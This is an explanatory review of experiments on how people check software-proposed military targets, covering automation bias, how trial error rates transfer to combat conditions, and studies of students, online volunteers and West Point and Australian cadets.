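# Participant selection and task realism in human-in-the-loop targeting trials

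## What a targeting trial measures and when its result holds in combat

A human-in-the-loop targeting trial tests how well people check targets that software proposes. The software proposes an object or a person as a target on a screen, and the participant accepts, rejects or changes the proposal. The organisers know the right answers, so they can count the mistakes. Armed forces and university researchers run such trials to learn whether a human check catches the software's errors, and which training or display improves the check.

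The United States already uses the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform supplied by Palantir, in combat. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) notes that Defense Department policy still requires humans to select every target. Yet trial participants are often students, cadets or rested staff working through a script, while a crew in combat may be exhausted, frightened and short of time, with a commander waiting for the strike. A trial result carries over when it also holds for people, tasks or conditions outside the trial.

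### One nomination, from detection to strike

A nomination is a target proposed by software or a human analyst. The operator is the person who accepts, rejects or changes the nomination. A decision-support system is software that offers recommendations a person may refuse.

Suppose a drone films a lorry park on the edge of a town. A computer-vision model labels one vehicle as a missile launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the footage and confirms or corrects the label. A user then selects the launcher as a target and compares the time to strike, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it. The user picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the effect on a video feed. The scene is invented, but the steps follow CSIS's description of Maven, which is based largely on the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

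At least two human judgments in this sequence can fail separately. The analyst may misidentify a person or object, for example by mistaking a grain lorry for a launcher. Or the identification may be right but the strike still wrong, because the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and against whom its members may use force) forbid a strike so close to houses. A trial in which participants only decide whether an object is a launcher or a lorry measures identification, but not the decision to strike.

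In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that Palantir can automate parts of its platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the system links sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. An experiment with a single yes-or-no button represents that arrangement fairly well, but it poorly represents the slower process that Defense One describes for planned strikes. In that process, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of protected sites, a specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and other staff turn the result into orders.

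In that slower process, an error can be in the database long before an operator sees the nomination. This seems to have happened in Minab, Iran, where a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. An operator who checked the nomination against the agency's records would have found a match. Trials usually give participants correct reference material, and trials that do so cannot reveal this kind of failure.

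### What the organisers count

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the participant followed it. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft, decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy, and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. With software nominations in place of advice, the sorting looks like this:

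| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is right | correct acceptance | wrong refusal |
| Nomination is wrong | wrong acceptance | correct refusal |

Wrong acceptances are the usual evidence of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Wrong refusals suggest algorithm aversion, which means refusing a machine's advice when it is right, or trusting it less than equally good human advice. Wrongly refusing the machine's advice is the safe error only when it recommends a strike, because then nobody fires. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification.

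An error rate also depends on what the researchers divide by. In the aircraft experiment, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those totals include rounds in which the advice was right, where no one could make this error. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates rose to 8.3% and 18.2%. The experimenters had made about half of the advice wrong, but in combat, how often an operator faces a wrong nomination depends on the quality of the software. The rate per wrong nomination is therefore the better one to apply to combat.

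Even that rate may change with the software's accuracy. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is almost always right than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants who often receive bad advice in an experiment may therefore be unusually alert.

Wrong refusals are harder to score. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when the participant switches to it. By that measure, cadets refused correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Only about half of the rounds carried correct advice, so the cadets would have had to refuse it nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. More likely, the count includes many cadets who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to switch. The researchers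 caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. They also could not measure failures to act without an alert, because participants could not correct anything until advice arrived.

Finally, a trial needs to record decision time. Operators can usually be more accurate if they take longer, so an error rate without a time is of little use for judging performance in a job where tempo, the rate at which a unit must handle targets, limits the seconds available for each. Kahn and colleagues set limits of ten or seven seconds. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants unlimited time once the target image reappeared. The error rates from these two experiments are not comparable because participants did not have the same amount of time to decide.

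### Four ways a trial can differ from combat

Social scientists call the general problem external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the classic definition from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which concerns how far a causal relationship holds "over variation in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". A slightly different division into people, task, conditions and consequences is more useful for targeting.

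Trial participants differ in training, age, experience and their reasons for taking part. Holbrook and colleagues ran much the same task on a university sample in a laboratory and on a larger, more varied sample online. Participants had to say whether an image had earlier carried an enemy or a civilian symbol, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The university sample's first answers were right in 72.1% of cases, and the online sample's in 65.0%. When the robot disagreed, the university sample reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases and the online sample in 67.3%. The change of setting and the different robots that the online participants met may each explain part of the gap. Still, the two groups of civilians differed by seven to nine points on these measures, which is a reason not to assume that soldiers would make errors at the same rate as students.

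The task includes the display, the information on it and the choices open to the operator. In both experiments, participants made their own identification before they received any advice. In Maven, the operator sees the yellow box first. An operator who has already committed to "civilian" has an opinion to defend, but one who starts from a labelled box may never form one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a period of deliberation before the AI's recommendation might reduce overtrust. If so, the design of these experiments would protect participants against the error under study. They also acknowledge that their task, a memory test with images shown for 650 milliseconds each, was not a model of military procedure.

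Conditions can change even when the people and task stay the same, for example when an operator reaches the twentieth hour of a shift. These conditions include fatigue, fear, noise and workload, which is the demand that simultaneous tasks place on an operator's attention. They also tend to occur together. A unit under attack has more nominations to handle, less time for each and less sleep, whereas an experiment typically varies one of these and holds the rest at comfortable levels. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful.

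The remaining difference between a trial and combat is the consequences of a mistake. The same experimenters reminded participants that errors could mean the deaths of children, and participants were less willing to reverse a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one. A scripted warning therefore does have some effect, but it only discourages harming civilians. A real operator may also fear that refusing a nomination will get friends killed or have to be explained to a superior, and student participants face neither pressure. Participants also know that someone is watching for errors, and may take more care for that reason alone (a Hawthorne effect).

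*Task realism* is how closely a trial's display, information, choices, time limits and consequences match those of the real job. A trial can have a realistic task but unrepresentative participants, or use experienced soldiers but give them an artificial task.

### Carrying an error rate over

There is a simple way to adjust a trial result for a different mix of conditions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain it with an experiment in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. Take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up. Demographers have done the same for about a century under the name of standardization. For targeting the formula becomes:

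$$\text{combat error}=\sum_{c}(\text{error rate in condition }c)\times(\text{share of combat decisions in condition }c)$$

If the errors are wrong acceptances per wrong nomination, "decisions" here means decisions on wrong nominations.

In an invented example, operators accept 4% of wrong nominations when calm and 12% when hurried. If 90% of decisions in a trial are calm, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%. If 70% of decisions in combat are hurried, the rate is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.6%. The rate doubles even though combat operators perform no worse in either condition than the trial participants did.

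*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) sets out methods that use outcomes from the trial and need only the characteristics of the target population. This is a practical advantage of the formula, because a force can log how many seconds each decision took far more easily than it can establish afterwards whether the decision was right.

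It also needs two assumptions. One is that people err at the same rate in the same condition in both settings. Dahabreh and colleagues call the equivalent assumption in medicine "strong and untestable", and say researchers must use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether it holds. The assumption fails most easily when one label covers different circumstances in the two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which researchers measure language skill instead of age. If skill stands in for age, and New Yorkers reach a given level at a different age, then people with equal skill in the two cities will respond differently to the same treatment. "Hurried" may be such a label. In a trial it can mean a rested cadet with a ten-second countdown on the screen, and in combat a crew with the same ten seconds and rockets landing nearby. Splitting "hurried" into finer conditions helps,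 but the trial then needs enough decisions in each one to measure its error rate.

The shares can also mislead, because the software may change them. Suppose that only 30% of decisions were hurried before the software arrived, so the formula gives 6.4%. If the software floods the unit with nominations and pushes the hurried share to 70%, the correct figure is 9.6%. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula is wrong in the medical version of this case, in which the treatment itself alters the variable used for weighting. The weights have to describe conditions with the treatment in place, so shares from before the introduction of a system sold on its speed are the wrong ones to use.

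The other assumption is that the trial included every condition that occurs in combat. Suppose a fifth of combat decisions take place under direct fire, which the trial never reproduced, and the other four fifths keep the mix above. Those four fifths contribute 0.8 × 9.6%, or about 7.7 points, to the combat error rate. The untested fifth adds nothing if operators under fire never err and 20 points if they always do. The trial data therefore show only that the combat error rate is between 7.7% and 27.7%.

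Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats missing data in the same way, splitting the cases into observed and unobserved and admitting ignorance about the unobserved part. The width of the range equals the untested share, so testing more participants in the quiet room would not narrow it, but adding assumptions would. If operators err at least as often under fire as when hurried, the lower end rises to about 10.1%. If they also err at most twice as often, the upper end falls to about 12.5%. The first assumption is easy to believe, but the second has no support and serves only to produce a usable number. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

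*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews other ways to handle an untested condition. Analysts can restrict the claim and report 9.6% only for decisions away from direct fire, which avoids overclaiming but no longer answers the commander's question. They can leave fire out of the calculation, which is safe only if fire hardly affects errors. Or they can fill the gap with a simulation model, as the paper proposes. For targeting, such a model would have to take its figures from other sources, such as studies of soldiers under stress, and would be no better than those figures.

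### Why a difference may hold when the rate does not

Many trials compare groups, for example to test whether operators with a certain kind of training make fewer errors than operators without it. The result can hold in combat even when both error rates change. If fear adds five percentage points to everyone's error rate, each rate from the trial is five points too low, but the gap between the groups is still correct. Dahabreh and colleagues prove more generally that a difference carries over under a weaker assumption than the rates need. Roughly, only the gap within each condition has to be the same in both settings.

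The gap may differ between conditions, though, and then the mix of conditions matters again. The invented cases below use the earlier shares, with 10% of decisions hurried in the trial and 70% in combat, and leave out direct fire.

| Effect of the training | Errors when calm, without and with | Errors when hurried, without and with | Reduction in trial | Reduction in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
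| Removes three points everywhere | 7%, 4% | 15%, 12% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Halves errors everywhere | 8%, 4% | 24%, 12% | 4.8 points | 9.6 points |
| Helps only when calm | 8%, 4% | 10%, 12% | 3.4 points | −0.2 points |

Like training that halves errors, a real blood-pressure treatment reduced risk by a constant ratio. In data used by Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, it cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level in patients at low and at higher risk alike. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points for the low-risk patients and by 8 points for the others, so only the ratio carried over between the groups. Colnet and colleagues nonetheless find the difference easier to carry over in general, because it requires adjusting only for factors that change the effect, while other measures usually require adjusting for everything that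 changes the risk. Only trials that publish errors separately for each condition can show which measure stays constant in targeting.

The last row of the table is worrying. The training might, for example, teach a checklist that catches errors when there is time for it but uses up the available seconds when there is not. If a trial published only its overall result, that result would favor the checklist, even though the checklist would do slightly more harm than good in combat. Untested conditions create even more uncertainty for comparisons than for single error rates. Suppose the first row is extended to include the fifth of decisions made under fire. The training could in principle prevent every error in those decisions or cause an error in every one, so without further assumptions its overall effect lies anywhere between a reduction of 22.4 points and an increase of 17.6. This range is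 twice as wide as the one for a single error rate, and even the direction of the effect is unknown.

Some effects recur across different groups of participants. Holbrook and colleagues found that a robot's random disagreement lowered accuracy in both of their samples, by 18.3 points among university participants and 23.7 points among online participants. This supports the direction of the effect in two civilian groups on one artificial task, but is only weak evidence of its size.

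Comparisons between cadets and civilians are also hard to interpret because people are not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets in the aircraft experiment knew more about AI than the public sample, had done better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several such differences but do not claim to have shown what caused the cadets' advantage. It might well hold with another display if it comes from a habit of checking advice, but if it comes from skill at recognising aircraft, it could disappear when the nominated target is a person in a doorway.

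## Experiments comparing students, the public and military cadets

Researchers have tested students on target identification since at least 2001, when Dzindolet and colleagues published *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked with or without an automated aid, which was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The probability that they relied on the aid when it was wrong was 0.27, and the probability that they ignored it when it was right was 0.13. Over-reliance was the more common error even with the least reliable aid.

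In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, participants had an M16A2 rifle with an identification aid that was correct either 100% or 60% of the time. The aid's reliability and the clarity of the view both affected how many friendly targets they engaged, but had no significant effect on how many enemies they missed. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only twelve participants. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) later studied the same subject in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*.

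More recent experiments present the adviser as AI, and one of them compares civilians with future officers.

### Students, online volunteers and a robot that disagrees at random

The drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues had two groups of participants. The first was 135 undergraduates who took part for course credit. Their average age was 21, and nearly four in five were women. The second was 423 Americans with an average age of 42, whom the researchers found through an online recruitment site and paid $4.50 each.

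Each participant flew twelve simulated drone missions. In each, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared briefly, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again. After one more comment from the robot, the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot disagreed at random in half of the missions, and participants never found out who had been correct. The instructions warned that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm simply by never firing.

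When the robot disagreed, the undergraduates reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases and the online group in 66.7%. A reversal could be from "civilian" to a missile strike or from "enemy" to withdrawal. After a disagreement, the undergraduates identified 53.8% of targets correctly and the online group 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

These figures mix harmful reversals with helpful ones, because sometimes the robot happened to be right. For the undergraduates a little algebra separates them. Let $x$ be the share of right first answers that they reversed after a disagreement, and $y$ the share of wrong ones. If their first answers were as accurate in these missions as overall (72.1%), then:

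$$0.721x + 0.279y = 0.583 \quad \text{(all reversed identifications)}$$

$$0.721(1-x) + 0.279y = 0.538 \quad \text{(all correct final identifications)}$$

The undergraduates gave up an estimated 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot contradicted them, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. The same calculation for the online group gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, which conflicts with the researchers' finding that online participants were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. The online group's first answers were probably less accurate in the disagreement missions than overall, so 70% is only a rough figure.

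Deferring to the robot could be reasonable. Holbrook and colleagues had used pilot tests to set the difficulty so that participants would be unsure but not guessing blindly, and average confidence in the first answer was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who barely remembers a symbol, cannot look again and believes the robot is better at the task has a fair reason to defer. An analyst who still has the drone footage on screen has less reason to, at least when deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher. The experiment is closer to cases that another look at the footage cannot resolve, such as whether a man on a roof is a lookout.

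The robot's appearance mattered little. The undergraduates responded similarly to a life-size humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine did, and 65.1% when a machine disagreed only through a text box. The text-box result is the most useful for targeting, because operators of military software read labels on a screen.

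### The aircraft task and the general public

The task that the West Point cadets later performed comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and with features partly or wholly hidden.

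After their first answer, participants usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In about a ninth of rounds, they received no advice and could not answer again.

The practice scores make all the later results harder to interpret. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, when guessing between the two possible answers would have produced an average of 2.5. Most participants had apparently not learned to recognise the aircraft, even with unlimited time and an unobstructed view. Following advice that is right half the time does not lower a guesser's average accuracy, and it is sensible if the adviser is supposed to be well tested.

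Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. With other characteristics held at their averages, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They read this as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

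But switching is an ambiguous measure. The advice was right or wrong at random, so a person who switches more often accepts more of both good and bad advice. The upper end of the curve also includes few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The curve is reasonable evidence that a little exposure to AI goes with more deference, but weaker evidence about what experts do.

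Horowitz and Kahn justify testing civilians on a military task by arguing that the public is often a good proxy for elites when there is no theoretical reason to expect different preferences. They cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's *Re-assessing elite-public gaps in political behavior* (2022) and a review he wrote with Jonathan Renshon. They add that there is no reason to assume the public would perform this identification task differently from the people who do it in real life.

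The argument is weak for targeting, whatever its merits in the study of foreign policy. Even if politicians and voters had similar preferences, that would be little evidence of whether a trained person recognises a tail shape in seven seconds. The researchers themselves say that relatively junior military personnel would do this job, so the relevant comparison is between civilians and trained operators. Horowitz and Kahn later helped to make a comparison closer to that one, and the result went against the assumption. West Point cadets scored 77% in the same practice rounds.

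### Recounting the West Point errors

In May 2025 the course director of West Point's compulsory introduction to international relations emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers. Of these, 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

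Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less reluctant to accept good advice. Their published error rates are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public.

The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, or 3,510 in total, and received AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 rounds with advice, very close to the reported 1,592. The 236 cadets also played five each and received advice in 44%, which gives 519, almost exactly the reported number. So the totals must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

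A fairer rate of automation bias would count only the rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer. Kahn and colleagues do not publish that number, but a rough estimate is possible. About half of the advice was wrong by design, or about 258 rounds for the cadets and 796 for the public. Suppose first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public. Wrong advice then contradicted a right answer about 199 times among the cadets, who switched to the wrong answer 20 times, and about 414 times among the public, who switched 143 times.

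The same method works for refusals. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and did not switch in 229, so they switched in about 29. Since 23% of first answers were wrong, they had only about 59 mistakes to correct, and they left about 30 uncorrected.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice** | | |
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
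| Share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Share of rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| **Refused right advice** | | |
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of rounds in which right advice contradicted a wrong answer (estimate) | 51% | 80% |

The cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice therefore remains after the correction and is probably larger. This depends little on the assumed accuracy. If the cadets' first answers had been right only 60% of the time and the public's 65%, the rates would be 13% for the cadets and 28% for the public.

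The refusal rates are much less certain, because each depends on a small difference between two large counts. If slightly more or less than half of the advice the cadets received happened to be correct, their 51% refusal rate could move by 15 points or more in either direction. Still, the similar published rates are no evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm, because those rates mostly count people who had nothing to change. The cadets may well have been better at accepting corrections too.

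The public seems to have accepted 35% of wrong corrections but only 20% of right ones, which is odd even for people who are guessing. The likely reason is that their first answers had improved since the practice rounds. If those answers were 65% accurate, both rates come to 28%, as if the public switched without regard to whether the advice was right. The cadets, by the same method as in the table, accepted about 10% of wrong corrections and about half of the right ones. They could apparently tell good advice from bad, at least on aircraft they had a fair chance of recognising.

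The drone and aircraft experiments can be compared using estimates made on the same basis. Undergraduates in the drone experiment abandoned a right answer about 53% of the time after AI contradicted it. In the aircraft experiment, young civilians did so 28% to 35% of the time and cadets about 10%. The average ages of the three groups are within two years of each other. The two civilian groups differ by about 20 points, nearly as much as the civilians and cadets who did the same task, so the error rates in either experiment depend on the task at least as much as on the participants. The aircraft task came with a guide to the shapes, while the drone task offered nothing to check an answer against, which may explain much of the difference between the civilian groups.

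All of the West Point error rates come from the easier rounds. In the harder rounds, a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of the error analysis. That makes sense for measuring bias, since participants can't fairly be blamed for missing a hidden tail. But smoke, camouflage and bad camera angles also hide features in combat, and the cadets' error rate on such targets is unknown. In the full public sample, participants switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, though tiredness or boredom may account for part of the increase because those rounds always came last.

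### Did military education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting, high-stakes decisions and AI probably explains the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further, but the researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after any course. The two groups also differed in several ways besides education.

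Skill at the task is the most obvious alternative explanation. The matched civilians scored 52% during practice, close to chance, while the cadets scored 77%. Someone who recognises an aircraft has a reason to reject wrong advice, even if they have no particular attitude to AI. West Point may have taught the cadets this skill, but they could also have arrived with better eyesight or read the instructions more carefully.

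At first sight, skill does not seem to explain why the cadets switched less often than the matched civilians. Across human and AI advice together, the cadets switched 14% of the time and the civilians 23%, a gap of nine points. In the full public sample, people with no correct practice answers switched after AI advice just over 25% of the time, and people with five correct answers 18% of the time, a drop of about 1.4 points per correct answer. The cadets averaged 1.25 more correct answers than the civilians, so skill should account for less than two points of the gap.

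A score out of five, however, is a poor measure of skill when most people are guessing. If every participant in the nine-country survey had tossed a coin, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 1.12. The actual figure was 1.21, so luck accounts for most of the variation. If the five rounds were equally hard, only about a fifth of the variation reflects real differences in ability, and the true effect of skill could be about five times larger than the raw comparison suggests, enough to explain nearly the whole gap. This calculation is crude, but it shows why adjusting for practice scores, as Kahn and colleagues' regression does, doesn't rule out skill as the explanation. Because the scores are such a noisy measure of skill, most of its effect remains after the adjustment and looks like an effect of West Point.

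Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. The cadets scored 0.53 on the knowledge index and the civilians 0.27. About 14% of cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original public sample. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, the cadets' knowledge should have put them past the point of greatest deference. But the regression showed no significant link between AI background and following wrong advice. It used only 870 rounds, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

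Some of the difference in knowledge must also come from when each group answered. In 2022 few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and by 2025 hundreds of millions had. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they also write that part of the cadets' lead in AI background is "undoubtedly due to the greater exposure to AI tools". No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of the group, because every cadet answered in 2025 and every civilian in 2022.

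Nationality is a similar problem. The cadets attend an American academy, while the civilians come from nine countries. The regression adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, but not for country. Comparing the cadets only with young American civilians would remove this problem but leave a much smaller sample.

Even if the groups matched on all of these points, selection effects would remain, because West Point selects its students and they choose to attend. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they may have been the more diligent ones. Surveying new cadets in their first week and again before graduation would come much closer to isolating the effect of the education. This design would still need a civilian university for comparison, since people's experience with AI changes over four years wherever they study.

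Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as another sign of good training, and connect it with West Point's aim of teaching cadets to trust a system as much as its accuracy warrants. In the experiment, though, the two kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so cadets gained nothing by trusting one more than the other. Outside the experiment, test results usually are informative, so the habit would be useful, but it would also make an operator vulnerable to software that passed its tests in one theatre and performs badly in another.

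The cadets did perform better, though this finding is based on only 20 wrong acceptances. The evidence that military education caused the difference is much weaker, and any estimate of how much a particular course would help has even less support.

### Motivation and familiar work

Participants' effort may matter as much as their ability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why experiments on AI advice contradict each other. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the studies with such evidence used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people small sums for short online tasks, and tested them on problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise, such as medical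 students, but on tasks that were not part of their work. Another three tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field and found much weaker automation bias. (These subtotals add up to ten, one more than the stated total, but the discrepancy does not change the pattern.) All four studies without automation bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly. An online worker who wants to finish quickly will accept a plausible answer, while a doctor who must treat the patient has reason to check it. If the same applies to targeting, experiments on students and online volunteers would overstate automation bias among professional operators.

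Differences in how seriously participants took the task could explain some of the results of the targeting experiments. Cadets who will soon command soldiers may take an aircraft identification task more seriously than members of a survey panel do. In the drone experiments, the paid online group deferred to the robot more often than the undergraduates did. But the online group's first answers were also less accurate, and the researchers had excluded people who admitted not taking the task seriously. Carelessness also would not explain why participants were more reluctant to reverse a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one.

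Ziadeh and Knoche's review also cannot separate motivation from competence, because experts on familiar tasks both care more about the answer and know more about the task. The studies it compares used different software and tasks, and in several of those that found automation bias, participants also had to make predictions, which are harder to check. A cleaner experiment would give experts and novices the same task and vary what they stand to lose from a mistake.

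Most of the expertise covered in the review is also civilian. According to the review, searching through images or text can tire people until they look only at what the AI has highlighted. This could affect professionals too. A radiologist may miss a tumour outside the circle. An analyst who watches drone footage for hours has much the same job, and may miss the children outside the yellow box. Neither the drone experiment nor the aircraft experiment could measure this failure to act without an alert.

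### Sergeants, mid-career officers and specialist analysts

Kahn and colleagues defend their use of cadets partly by arguing that the US Army overwhelmingly picks its senior leaders from West Point graduates. That is a good reason to study cadets to learn how future generals will think about AI, but it is less helpful for the question of who will accept or reject nominations next year. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers list non-commissioned officers, officers of other services and mid- to late-career officers as groups for future experiments, and think they could be more or less prone to these errors.

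Sergeants and other enlisted operators may have had no university education and none of West Point's teaching on AI, but they would not necessarily do worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country sample, people with more education switched slightly more often, by about half a percentage point for each level on the researchers' scale. A sergeant who has watched sensors fail on exercises for ten years may have better reasons than a cadet to distrust a label given with high confidence, or may instead have learned that questioning the system delays everyone. Experiments on cadets cannot show which is true, because cadets have no such experience.

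Mid-career officers often decide whether to approve a strike after someone else has identified the target, so they review a colleague's judgment along with the software's. They also follow procedures that others have written. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, and they suggest team experiments to study this. A cadet working alone at a computer, without a commander or subordinates, cannot reproduce that situation. Age by itself may matter little, since it had almost no effect on switching in the civilian survey, but a 45-year-old civilian lacks an officer's twenty years of experience in a chain of command.

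Specialist analysts' results would probably differ most from the cadets', but it is hard to say in which direction. Analysts know the objects, the terrain and the usual mistakes of their sensors, and the pattern in Ziadeh and Knoche's review suggests that this knowledge protects them. However, each cadet received AI advice in only four or five of the ten rounds, from an aid with no track record, and about half of that advice was wrong. An analyst uses the same software every day and may have confirmed thousands of correct labels before the first serious error appears. Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines, which suggests that such a history would weaken the analyst's vigilance. To find out, researchers would have to test working analysts on software they already trust, with a few wrong nominations hidden among many right ones.

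## Experiments that imitate weapon displays and targeting software

A remote weapon station lets a gunner fire from shelter while watching a camera feed, and software can now label the people and objects in that feed. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether such labels change a gunner's decision to shoot. The participants were 81 trainee officers from all three services at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Four had combat experience, and ten had operated a remote weapon.

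### Australian cadets at a remote gun

Each cadet played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues who were on foot. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

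In half the clips, someone in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past a friendly soldier with a gun or a phone. The researchers counted a shot as correct if the person produced a weapon and wrong if the person produced a camera or a phone. They also added text labels that imitated Athena AI, a commercial recognition system. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none.

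The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

To reach this result, the researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a clip raises or lowers the odds of a correct decision. For the cabin clips in clear footage, averaged over clothing and labels, the model is:

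$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=0.84-1.72\,d$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct decision, and $d$ is −1 for a rifle and +1 for a camera. A rifle gives 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, which corresponds to a probability of 93%. A camera gives −0.88, or 29%. The same calculation for the other clips produces this table:

| Object (correct decision) | Correct, clear footage | Correct, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle (shoot) | 93% | 82% |
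| Camera (hold fire) | 29% | 14% |
| Gun (shoot) | 96% | 98% |
| Phone (hold fire) | 94% | 87% |

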